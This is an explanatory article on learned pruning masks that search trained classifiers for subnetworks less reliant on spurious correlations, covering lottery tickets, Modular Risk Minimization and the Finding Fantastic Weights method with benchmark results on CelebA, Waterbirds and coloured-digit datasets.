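# Learned pruning masks that search trained networks for subnetworks free of spurious correlations

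## Spurious correlations and how a pruning mask is learned

A neural network classifier learns to label examples, such as photographs of camels and cows, from a training set that people have already labeled. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit feeds into the next, until its predictions match the labels. This procedure does not distinguish features that determine the label from features that merely accompany it. If most of the camels in the training set stand in a desert, the network can lower its error by detecting sand. The link between sand and camels is then a spurious correlation, and the background is a spurious attribute because it goes with the label in the training data without determining it. A network that relies on the background does well on photographs that resemble its training set but badly on a camel in a meadow.

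Most remedies for spurious correlations change the data or retrain the network. Pruning deletes some of a network's weights or whole units, generally to make it smaller and faster, but several research groups have pruned trained classifiers to make them depend less on a spurious attribute. They leave the trained weights as they are and search for a pruning mask, a set of zeros and ones that marks which weights or units to keep. The remaining weights or units form a subnetwork. The searches differ mostly in how much someone must already know about the spurious attribute. They also raise the question of whether trained networks generally contain such subnetworks already or the search creates them.

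### Groups and how to score them

The usual example comes from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with annotated attributes. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the annotators recorded it. A group consists of the examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so there are four groups here: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. A group label identifies an example's group. If the class label is already known, the group label adds only the value of the spurious attribute.

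The groups differ greatly in size. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (a little under 1%) show blond men. Women without blond hair make up about 44%, men without blond hair 41% and blond women 14%. (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, give the same four shares but swap the two groups of women.) Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this task using empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which minimises the average loss over the training set. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The network reached 94.8% accuracy on the test images overall and 41.1% on its worst group.

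The same network was at least 99.9% accurate on the training images in every group. It had fitted the few blond men among them but failed to generalise from them. A fully trained network makes hardly any mistakes on its training set, which is a problem for any method that uses those mistakes to locate the misleading examples.

Average accuracy hides the problem, since blond men barely count in it. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of each of the three larger groups and on 41% of blond men. With the groups in their training proportions, its average accuracy is about 97.5%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group,

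$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g,$$

and here it is 41%. Unbiased accuracy is the accuracy on a test set in which the spurious attribute and the label are unrelated. If all four groups are equally large, it is the plain mean of the four accuracies, about 84% in this case. Worst-group accuracy is the stricter score, and it can also be the noisier one, because it may rest on few test images.

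Papers that use ten-class benchmarks tend to categorize individual examples instead of groups. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call an example bias-aligned if its spurious attribute points to the correct label and bias-conflicting if it points to a wrong one. In CelebA, a blond woman is bias-aligned and a blond man is bias-conflicting, but the terms fit this dataset only loosely. Dark-haired women are nominally bias-conflicting too, because they go against the association of women with blond hair, yet they are the largest group, and almost all of the task's difficulty comes from the blond men.

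Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a remedy, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which later work uses as a point of comparison. It trains the network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Combined with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data perfectly, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.3%. The method requires a group label for every training example and trains all the weights.

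### The benchmarks

The simplest test bed adds colour to MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) introduced Biased MNIST, in which each of the ten digits has its own background colour. An image gets the colour of its digit with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. At ρ = 0.1, all ten colours are equally likely for every digit, so colour doesn't help predict the digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues train at values such as 0.99 and test at 0.1, where a network that uses only colour would score 10%.

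Colored MNIST puts the colour on the digit itself. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) describes four such training sets, with 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% bias-conflicting images. Difficulty depends on more than the share of these images. *Learning from Failure* (2020) also varies the noise in the colour values, based on the observation that a network is more likely to pick up a spurious attribute that is easy to read. It reports accuracy on bias-conflicting images separately from accuracy on the unbiased test set.

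Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the Colored MNIST design to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and ships. Each class has a characteristic image corruption, such as frost or altered brightness, in place of a colour. The training sets come in the same four proportions. The objects are harder to recognise than digits, so the shortcut helps a network more.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is a water or land background. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

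In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, unlike in the training set. Researchers use validation data to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so a method tuned on this validation set benefits from a balance that the training set lacks. Sagawa and colleagues point this out, and expect tuning to be harder and noisier where the validation set is skewed too.

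Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Le and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.9% on Waterbirds and 49.7% on CelebA, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% and 41.1%. Training settings alone produce differences this large, so a gain is most informative when the baseline comes from the same paper. The benchmarks are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA, and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also changes the make-up of the minority groups between training and test, which lowered one earlier method's worst-group accuracy by about 34.7%. A high score on the standard test set can therefore depend on which minority examples it contains.

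### From lottery tickets to learned masks

The idea that a large network contains a good small one took its current form in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Engineers could already delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without loss of accuracy, but the resulting small network usually did worse than the original when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin got around this by training a network, deleting the weights of smallest magnitude, resetting each surviving weight to its value before training, and training the small network from there. In most experiments they repeated the cycle several times.

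Suppose a network with starting weights θ₀ reaches test accuracy *a* after *j* training steps. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that there is a mask *m* with few ones such that the network with starting weights *m* ⊙ θ₀ (each weight multiplied by its mask entry) reaches at least that accuracy in at most *j* steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. In a small network for MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. The subnetwork then took about two and a half times as long and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, so the arrangement of the surviving connections could not fully explain the ticket's performance.

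Frankle and Carbin picked weights by magnitude, retrained those that remained, and measured accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, so a winning ticket is not necessarily free of spurious correlations. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) covers later work, including proofs that large random networks contain subnetworks that are accurate without any weight training. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues applied the idea to spurious correlations in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021). Their functional lottery ticket hypothesis claims that a full network contains a subnetwork that generalises better than the whole when the data distribution shifts.

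Searching for such a subnetwork requires a way to choose weights by what they do. Zhang and colleagues and several later groups adopted the method from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), which freezes the trained weights and trains the mask by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train weights. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each adjustable number, then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A mask entry cannot be adjusted this way directly because it must be either 0 or 1.

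### Training the mask

Csordás and colleagues get round the obstacle by giving each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$, its logit, and letting the logit determine the probability of keeping the weight. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}.$$

A logit of 0 means a keep-probability of one half. The search starts with every keep-probability at 0.9, a logit of about 2.2, so the network is nearly complete at first.

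At each training step the search draws a random mask from these probabilities. A plain coin toss would give the right frequencies, but a coin toss has no gradient. The Gumbel-sigmoid trick moves the randomness into a separate noise term. For each weight, the search draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log\left(\log U_1 / \log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right).$$

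The result $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with $l_i$. The noise is distributed so that $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, whatever the temperature τ. The temperature controls how close $s_i$ tends to lie to 0 or 1, and it scales the gradient. Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

The next step rounds $s_i$ to 0 or 1. Leaving it fractional would let the search rescale weights, and a rescaled network may compute something new. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, however, so an ordinary gradient would vanish at this point. The straight-through estimator gets past this by rounding in the forward direction and pretending in the backward direction that no rounding took place:

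$$b_i = \left[\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5) - s_i\right]_{\text{stop}} + s_i.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The two copies of $s_i$ cancel, so the value of $b_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The subscript "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients, which leaves only the smooth $s_i$ at the end. The network then runs with the weights $w_i b_i$, and each logit receives the gradient

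$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\cdot\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}.$$

This is an approximation because it uses the slope of a different function from the one the network computes. Csordás and colleagues argue that the error is limited because any path from the loss back to a logit passes through only one such rounding. They also draw four to eight masks per batch to make the estimate more stable.

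So far a weight that makes no difference would keep its initial probability of 0.9. A sparsity penalty changes that. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pushes every logit down at a constant rate, and a weight survives only if the classification loss pushes back hard enough. At the end the noise goes, and the final mask keeps each weight with $\sigma(l_i) > 0.5$. Sparsity is the share that the mask removes. To check that the result does not depend on luck, Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same task on the same image network. The weights that both masks kept made up on average 93% of the weights that either kept.

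*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a software library with two other ways to learn a mask. One samples from a different distribution, and the other uses no randomness and gradually hardens a soft mask into zeros and ones. De Moura Matos and colleagues also avoid randomness, lowering the temperature of a sigmoid during training. Masks can be unstructured, with one entry per weight, or structured, switching off whole neurons, image filters or attention heads, which makes the network faster on ordinary hardware. Some searches end with fine-tuning, which trains the surviving weights further once the mask is fixed. Fine-tuning changes the original weights, so the score before it is the relevant one for judging what the original network contained.

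### What the first masks found

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks divide their work into modules. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then trained a mask on one part of the task to see which weights that part required. In networks that could both add and multiply, the two operations used partly separate weights, with most of the overlap in the input and output layers. Networks that had to perform the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers learned it twice. When the researchers deleted the weights needed for the first pair, a feedforward network's accuracy on that pair fell to 20%, but it still got 94% of the second pair right. They concluded that common networks specialise but do not reuse what they have learned.

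In an image experiment that bears directly on spurious features, they trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out of the search set, the data on which the mask is trained. The subnetwork did much worse on the missing class and only slightly worse on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the subnetwork misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which share their blue background.

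Another experiment used SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. This time the network first learned the full range of commands. Csordás and colleagues then trained a mask on a restricted selection of them, and the resulting subnetwork failed on combinations outside that selection. The original network had the weights for those combinations, but the examples used to train the mask did not require them.

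Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, instead searched for a subnetwork using the hard cases. Their Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, translated English into Japanese with 99.9% accuracy on familiar sentence structures but only 47.0% on a structure absent from its training data. When they trained a mask on some sentences with the new structure and tested it on others, accuracy rose to 91.4%, with almost no loss on the familiar structures. However, they concluded that the subnetwork relied partly on a method that ignores sentence structure, because its accuracy did not collapse when they erased the information about grammatical dependencies from it. A large gain on hard examples is therefore good evidence that a mask helps, but much weaker evidence that the subnetwork uses the intended features.

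### A worked example with four weights

A classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows why the search set matters so much. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The classifier takes four features, each also +1 or −1. The first is reliable and always equals the label. The other three are spurious, and each agrees with the label with some probability, independently of the others. After training, the reliable feature has a weight of 1 and each spurious feature has a weight of 0.6, and these weights are frozen. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

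The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin *m* is the weighted sum multiplied by the label. If all three spurious features agree with the label, the margin is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 and the loss is 0.059. If all three disagree, the margin is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 1.171. The mean loss depends on how often each case occurs in the search set:

| Spurious weights kept | Mean loss if each spurious feature agrees 95% of the time | Mean loss if each agrees 50% of the time |
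|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.348 |
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The search keeps all three spurious weights on the skewed search set, where each one lowers the loss, and removes them on the balanced set, where each one raises it. The gradients push toward these outcomes from the first step. With all weights in place, the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask entry of one spurious weight is about −0.033 on the skewed data, which pushes the entry's logit up, and about +0.065 on the balanced data, which pushes it down.

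The left-hand column reflects how the logistic loss falls as the margin grows, even when the prediction is already right. The classifier with only the reliable weight never makes a mistake, but its margin is just 1. A mask cannot enlarge that weight, so the only way to gain margin is to keep the spurious weights. On the skewed data, keeping them causes an error on one in 8,000 examples. These errors occur when all three spurious features disagree with the label, and accuracy on those examples is zero.

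A search set can be somewhat unbalanced and still give the better mask. In this example, the preference between masks switches when the spurious features agree with the label about 60% of the time. This threshold would change with different weights.

The sparsity penalty can't be relied on to remove the spurious weights either. A penalty on each kept weight first removes the weights whose removal raises the loss least. Here those are the spurious weights, because each is smaller than the reliable one, and a penalty of the right strength would remove them all even on skewed data. But if the same total weight of 1.8 were on a single spurious feature that agrees 95% of the time, removing the reliable weight would raise the loss by 0.128 and removing the spurious one would raise it by 0.199, so the penalty would remove the reliable weight first.

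De Moura Matos and colleagues also warn that, in deep networks, a mask trained on the original skewed data may select a subnetwork that does well on that data but poorly on an unbiased set. They keep the skewed data and give the rare groups more weight in the loss. This has much the same effect as balancing the search set, but it requires knowing which examples belong to those groups.

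## The 2021 search of a colour-biased digit classifier

Zhang and colleagues presented their study at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. They first wanted to know whether a colour-biased network contains a subnetwork that recognises digits without relying on colour. To find out, they trained the mask on data distributed like the test data, where colour no longer helped to predict the digit. They then proposed a general method for finding such a subnetwork.

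### The linear argument

The idea came from linear classifiers, where pruning a feature means setting its weight to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the label and all features are binary. The invariant feature, whose relation to the label never changes, contains all the information needed to predict the label. Many spurious features also correlate with the label in the training data. Zhang and colleagues compare a regular classifier with a sparse one. If there are enough spurious features, the two do about equally well on data from the training distribution, but the sparse classifier has a better margin and higher accuracy when the distribution shifts.

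The number of spurious features matters because small weights add up. Suppose the classifier from the worked example had 100 spurious features instead of three, still with a weight of 0.6 each. On data where each spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, the classifier would almost never make a mistake, and neither would one that used only the reliable feature. On data where each agrees half the time, the spurious features would usually outweigh the reliable one, and accuracy would drop to about 54%, compared with 87.5% for three spurious features and 100% for none.

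Margins must be divided by the length of the weight vector before they can be compared, because doubling every weight doubles the margin without changing any prediction. After this division, the average margin on the balanced data is 0.16 for the classifier with 100 spurious features and 1 for the sparse one. On the skewed data, the classifier with the spurious features has the larger average margin, about 9. The argument is a reason to want the sparse classifier, but it doesn't provide a way to find it from skewed data.

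### The digit module

To test the idea in a deep network, Zhang and colleagues built FullColoredMNIST, a ten-class set of coloured digits in which colour is the spurious attribute. They studied networks trained by four methods: ordinary training, group DRO, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx). The last two require training data from several environments, meaning batches collected under different conditions. For example, colour might match the digit 80% of the time in one environment and 60% in another, while the digit's shape is equally informative in both.

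IRM looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every environment, and REx penalises differences in loss between environments. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the two penalties as

$$J_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_e \lVert \nabla_v R_e \rVert^2, \qquad J_{\text{REx}} = \operatorname{Var}_e(R_e),$$

where $R_e$ is the loss in environment *e* and *v* stands for the weights of the final classifier. The first penalty is zero if no small change to the final classifier would lower the loss in any environment. The second is zero if all environments have the same loss.

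Zhang and colleagues then froze the trained weights and learned a mask with the Gumbel-sigmoid method described above. According to Le and colleagues, the search set was balanced in colours and digits, and the search could isolate a subnetwork that predicted either only digits or only colours. The digit subnetwork was highly accurate even though the full network suffered badly from the spurious correlation.

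Since the weights were frozen, the mask could only remove connections. The colour-biased network must therefore have already contained a subnetwork that could recognise digits, even though the full network's predictions followed colour. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the view that methods such as IRM and REx select features. The REx penalty works well only if it is introduced at about the hundredth training step, which would make sense if the network first learns a range of features and the penalty then selects among them.

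They generalise the result as the functional lottery ticket hypothesis introduced above. In symbols, a trained network with weights $\tilde w$ has a mask *m* such that

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(m \odot \tilde w) > \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(\tilde w),$$

where the accuracy is measured on data from a shifted distribution. Any improvement would satisfy this inequality, so the hypothesis is weaker than their other claim, that biased models contain unbiased subnetworks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, define the ticket differently, as the subnetwork that generalises best after training from scratch. Their version concerns the arrangement of the connections more than the weights the original network had learned.

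### Modular Risk Minimization

Zhang and colleagues turned the probe into a training method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), which has three steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Freeze its weights and search for a mask that gives a sparse subnetwork with the desired behaviour under distribution shift.
3. Return the surviving weights to their values before training, and retrain the subnetwork from there.

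The second step has nearly the same objective as the mask search described earlier, a classification loss plus a sparsity penalty. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, write this penalty with the absolute values of the logits. The objective doesn't refer to colour, so the examples used to compute the loss determine whether the search removes colour or digit weights. The method can also be combined with IRM, REx or group DRO, and these combinations are called ModIRM, ModREx and ModDRO.

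The second step of MRM uses extra information about the test domain in the oracle version, but only the training data in the practical version. The oracle search is a good test of whether a digit subnetwork exists, because a failure could not be due to a skewed search set. But its accuracy does not measure how well the method works on an unfamiliar distribution, because the mask has been fitted to the test distribution, even though the weights have not.

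Someone who has only biased data cannot run the oracle search. Park and colleagues, who later devised a search for that situation, point out that the 2021 method needs enough examples known to be bias-conflicting. Wang and colleagues consider full access to data from the shifted distribution unrealistic. Searching with the biased training set would cause the same problem as in the four-weight example, where every spurious weight survived because it lowered the loss. Anyone who had a large balanced set with digit labels could also train the weights on it, so the mask would be worth using only if it worked better than that simpler option.

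The third step follows Frankle and Carbin's procedure for lottery tickets. To examine how much initialisation matters for MRM, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a method to see what it contributes. As with fine-tuning, only the accuracy before retraining is evidence of what the biased network contained.

A second ablation varied the relationship between colour and label. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned structure is invariant to any such relationship. This counts against the explanation that the oracle mask merely cancels the particular pairing of colours and digits in the training set, since such a mask should fail when the pairing changes. However, a limited set of colour schemes cannot show invariance to every relationship, and all of the schemes concern colour, which is easy to separate from shape.

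### Accuracy in later reruns

Wang and colleagues reran MRM on three datasets. The first contains coloured digits, and 80% of the images in one training environment and 60% in the other have the background colour assigned to their digit. The remaining training images and all the test images have random colours. The second dataset has photographed objects on coloured backgrounds, in the same proportions. The third has them on real scenes, with proportions of 90% and 70%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, before and after adding MRM to each training method.

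| Training method | Coloured digits | Objects on colours | Objects on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 → 81.0 | 59.2 → 60.7 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| IRM | 78.0 → 89.3 | 62.9 → 64.5 | 36.9 → 36.9 |
| REx | 87.8 → 92.2 | 64.7 → 64.5 | 36.7 → 36.7 |
| Group DRO | 62.9 → 80.5 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 31.3 → 29.4 |
| Ordinary training on unbiased data | 94.0 | 75.8 | 45.5 |

The gains on coloured digits are large, but the colour bias was mild. A classifier that used only colour would get 10% of the test images right, so a network at 62.2% was already recognising many of the digits. Its training data also contained far more bias-conflicting images than the Colored MNIST sets described earlier, where they make up 0.5% to 5% of the images. On the two object datasets, MRM changed accuracy little and lowered it about as often as it raised it.

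Zhou and colleagues used a harder version of the coloured digits, with added label noise and a correlation between colour and label that was reversed at test time. Ordinary training on 50,000 images reached 25% to 28% accuracy, depending on network width, while networks trained without the spurious feature reached about 76%. In the narrowest network, with 64 units per layer, IRM alone reached 56.4%, and adding MRM raised that to 62.5%. In the widest, with 640 units per layer, adding MRM lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 55.9%. Combined with REx, MRM raised accuracy at every width, by between 0.8 and 7.4 points.

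They also trained sparse networks with the ordinary loss, without an IRM or REx penalty, learning the weights and mask together. This improved on ordinary training by less than three points at every width. Sparsity alone did little here, and most of the improvement came from information about environments. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, found a similar pattern when they learned a mask during training and penalised features that were not reused across environments. On coloured digits, their mask raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2% with ordinary training and from 67.7% to 71.9% with IRM.

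MRM did much worse in a larger network. Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on objects with coloured backgrounds and found that adding MRM lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 58.4% with IRM, and from 73.8% to 55.7% with REx. They attribute the drop to training the dense network before learning the mask. In their account, a large network can fill up with spurious and random features during that training, and the mask then discards the invariant ones. Their own method, which limits the number of weights throughout training, reached 87.4% with IRM on the same data.

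They also checked whether MRM had removed the colour information. On a two-colour digit set, they trained a small second network to predict an image's colour from the first network's internal representation. It was right 89.2% of the time after IRM and 83.4% after MRM, compared with 50% for guessing. The subnetwork clearly still encoded colour, although its predictions need not have depended on it.

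Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues label their MRM results as oracle or practical. Each group was also proposing a competing method, so it had little reason to tune MRM as carefully as its own. In both reruns, though, MRM's benefit was unreliable outside small networks and simple images.

### Networks without a digit module

Even the oracle search fails if the network never learned the invariant feature. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tests MRM on images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The top digit is a 0 or a 1, and the bottom digit is a 7 or a 9. In the training data both digits predict the class perfectly, but 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart, and the network learned to ignore the bottom digit completely. When the top digit was random, the subnetworks that MRM found did no better than chance. The paper concludes that MRM works only if the spurious feature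 is imperfectly predictive, for example if it predicts the class 90% of the time.

A few oddly coloured digits in the training data may not be enough either. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a network on Biased MNIST with 99.9% of the images in their digit's usual colour. It scored 10% on the unbiased test set, the same as random guessing. They searched it using unbiased data but found no subnetwork that did well, and they suggest that none may exist at this level of bias. The 2021 result therefore depends on the original training data containing enough oddly coloured digits for the network to learn something about their shapes, even if it still predicts mostly from colour.

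## Fantastic Weights: a search with unbiased data and labels of the spurious attribute

*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for colour, which the 2021 objective lacked. Its method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), uses an unbiased search set in which every image is labelled with both its class and its spurious attribute. FFW never retrains the weights it keeps.

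### The gates

FFW starts from a classifier that has gone through ordinary training and treats it as two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the task classifier, the final layer, turns that list into a class. Both parts keep their weights. Each weight $w$ in the encoder gets an adjustable number $m$, which controls a gate:

$$\hat w = w \cdot g(m), \qquad g(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ 2\,\sigma(m/\tau) & \text{if } m < 0. \end{cases}$$

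Every gate is fully open at the start, so the search begins with the original network. Unlike the method of Csordás and colleagues, it draws no random masks and has no sparsity penalty.

The temperature τ determines how sharply a gate closes below zero. At *m* = −0.5, a gate lets through 76% of its weight when τ is 1, 54% at 0.5, 24% at 0.25 and 4% at 0.125. The search trains the gates until performance on validation data levels off, then halves the temperature and continues training. It stops when the network performs as it would at a temperature of zero, where every weight is either kept intact or removed.

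In the structured version, a gate multiplies the output of a whole neuron or filter. Nahon and colleagues also considered masking only the encoder's output, but thought this unlikely to work because colour and shape may be mixed across many of the output numbers. In that case, removing any subset of them would lose information about both. Gates deeper in the encoder can stop information about colour from reaching the output.

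### Reading the attribute

To measure how much colour information gets through, FFW attaches a second classifier to the encoder's output. This auxiliary head has as many parameters as the task classifier and learns to name the spurious attribute. Its own training does not affect the gates. The gates minimise

$$J = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, I(B;\hat B),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, $B$ is the true attribute, $\hat B$ is the head's prediction and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The head and the gates train together, so the head can adapt as the gates remove information.

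The second term is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(B;\hat B) = \sum_{b,\hat b} p(b,\hat b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b,\hat b)}{p(b)\,p(\hat b)}.$$

It is zero if the two variables are independent. For *N* equally common colours and a head that is right with probability *a* and spreads its mistakes evenly, it equals

$$\log_2 N + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{N-1}.$$

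With ten colours, a perfect head gives 3.32 bits, a head that is right half the time gives 0.74 bits, and random guessing gives zero.

Nahon and colleagues chose to minimise mutual information rather than maximise the head's error, because a high error does not mean that the information is gone. They rejected gradient inversion, which flips the sign of the head's gradient so that the encoder changes in the direction that makes the head worse. They cite *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) for this technique. That paper set out to remove colour information from the internal features of a digit classifier. Suppose a head guesses a person's gender and is wrong every time. Reversing its answers would give the correct gender in every case, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for a head that is always right. Minimising mutual information instead pushes the head toward answers unrelated to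 gender, which would be right about half the time.

Nahon and colleagues present the head's accuracy as an upper bound on the attribute information that the task classifier can use. De Moura Matos and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, later worked out when this holds. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the attribute, then

$$I(B;\hat B) - I(B;\hat Y) = H(B\mid\hat Y) - H(B\mid\hat B).$$

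The right-hand side cannot be negative if the head predicts the attribute perfectly, since the last term is then zero. Fantastic Weights acknowledges that this condition may fail. A successful mask makes it fail, because the head can no longer predict the attribute. A low score is still good evidence that the mask has removed the attribute, since the head is as large as the task classifier and is trained specifically to predict the attribute. A stricter test would train a new head on the finished subnetwork, but the published scores come from the head used in the search.

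### When removing a feature hurts

Removing an attribute helps only if the task can do without it. A classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones would get worse if it lost colour. Nahon and colleagues describe this trade-off with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, φ, is how much the network relies on the attribute, and the second, *K*, is how much the task itself depends on it. Removing the attribute adds an error of *K*(1 − φ). If ρ is the share of bias-aligned examples, the probability of a correct prediction in their model is

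$$\rho\,[1-K(1-\varphi)] + (1-\rho)(1-\varphi)(1-K).$$

A network that relies entirely on the attribute (φ = 1) is right with probability ρ, and one that ignores it (φ = 0) is right with probability 1 − *K*. Ignoring the attribute therefore improves accuracy only if *K* is less than 1 − ρ. This means *K* must be below 0.1 on data with 90% bias-aligned examples, but only below 0.9 on an unbiased test set with ten colours, where ρ is 0.1. So the same mask can lower accuracy on skewed data and raise it on unbiased data.

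The model is rough. Its probabilities do not sum to 1 for most values of φ and *K*, and the paper does not estimate *K* for any of its datasets. The general point does not depend on these details. Nahon and colleagues conclude that debiasing means balancing features, which may not require removing any of them completely.

### Biased MNIST

For Biased MNIST, Nahon and colleagues made two sets of 60,000 digits each. In the first, which they used to train the classifier, at least 99% of the backgrounds had the digit's usual colour. In the second, colour and digit were unrelated, and they used 36,000 of its images to train the mask, 12,000 for validation and 12,000 for testing. MNIST contains only 70,000 digits, so the two sets must overlap heavily, and the classifier had probably seen most of the test digits on other backgrounds. This may have raised all the scores a little, including those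 of the full network.

The table gives accuracy on unbiased images in per cent, with the head's accuracy at predicting the colour in brackets. Random guessing would score 10% on either task.

| Bias-aligned training images | Full network | Mask over weights | Mask over filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.46 (98.45) | 97.79 (15.74) | 97.63 (16.89) |
| 99.5% | 74.23 (99.75) | 97.30 (17.14) | 96.68 (19.03) |
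| 99.7% | 46.04 (99.96) | 89.36 (27.84) | 92.46 (22.59) |

In the first row, readable colour information falls from about 3.2 bits to 0.02 if the head spreads its mistakes evenly. Digit accuracy also rises, so the mask does not simply damage the network. The gains are larger in the other two rows, although the search mostly fails at 99.9%. Part of the gain at 99.7% may come from a weak baseline, since De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a network of the same design at that level and got 66.1% before any pruning.

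The weight masks in the table removed between 36% and 47% of the weights. As a control, Nahon and colleagues removed half the weights by magnitude, which left digit accuracy at 88.06% and colour accuracy at 99.04%. When they removed 90%, digit accuracy fell to 31%, while colour accuracy was still 98%. Magnitude pruning therefore destroyed the digit information first, so the benefit of FFW must come from which weights it removes. The paper also shows a heat map of the image regions that most affect a prediction. After pruning, the highlighted area moved from the surroundings of a sample digit to the digit itself, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single image.

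Nahon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty at 99% alignment:

| γ | Digit accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) | Weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.17 | 21.49 | 39.72 |
| 5 | 98.07 | 15.94 | 41.49 |
| 10 | 97.79 | 15.74 | 46.50 |
| 20 | 97.52 | 17.10 | 46.90 |
| 50 | 93.68 | 16.02 | 51.81 |
| 200 | 23.31 | 10.61 | 52.13 |

They chose γ = 10 for all other experiments, as an intermediate value that kept colour accuracy below 20%. Digit accuracy was highest with the weakest penalty, however, and they do not report a run without one. On unbiased images, the classification loss alone already works against colour, as in the four-weight example. The sweep gives no sign that the penalty improves digit accuracy, though it does make colour harder to read. (An appendix figure labels the sweep as validation results, but the values at γ = 10 match the main results exactly, so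 the 97.79% may be a validation score.)

### CelebA and two colours at once

On CelebA, Nahon and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and an unbiased search set of only 437 images. The mask raised hair-colour accuracy from 80.42% to 87.08%, and the head's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 72.22% to 50.00%, which is no better than guessing. Masking whole filters gave nearly the same hair-colour accuracy, 86.95%. The paper quotes 85.4% for group DRO and 91.4% for BCon+BBal, which retrains the whole network using labels of the spurious attribute. It does not give worst-group accuracy, so the result for blond men is unknown.

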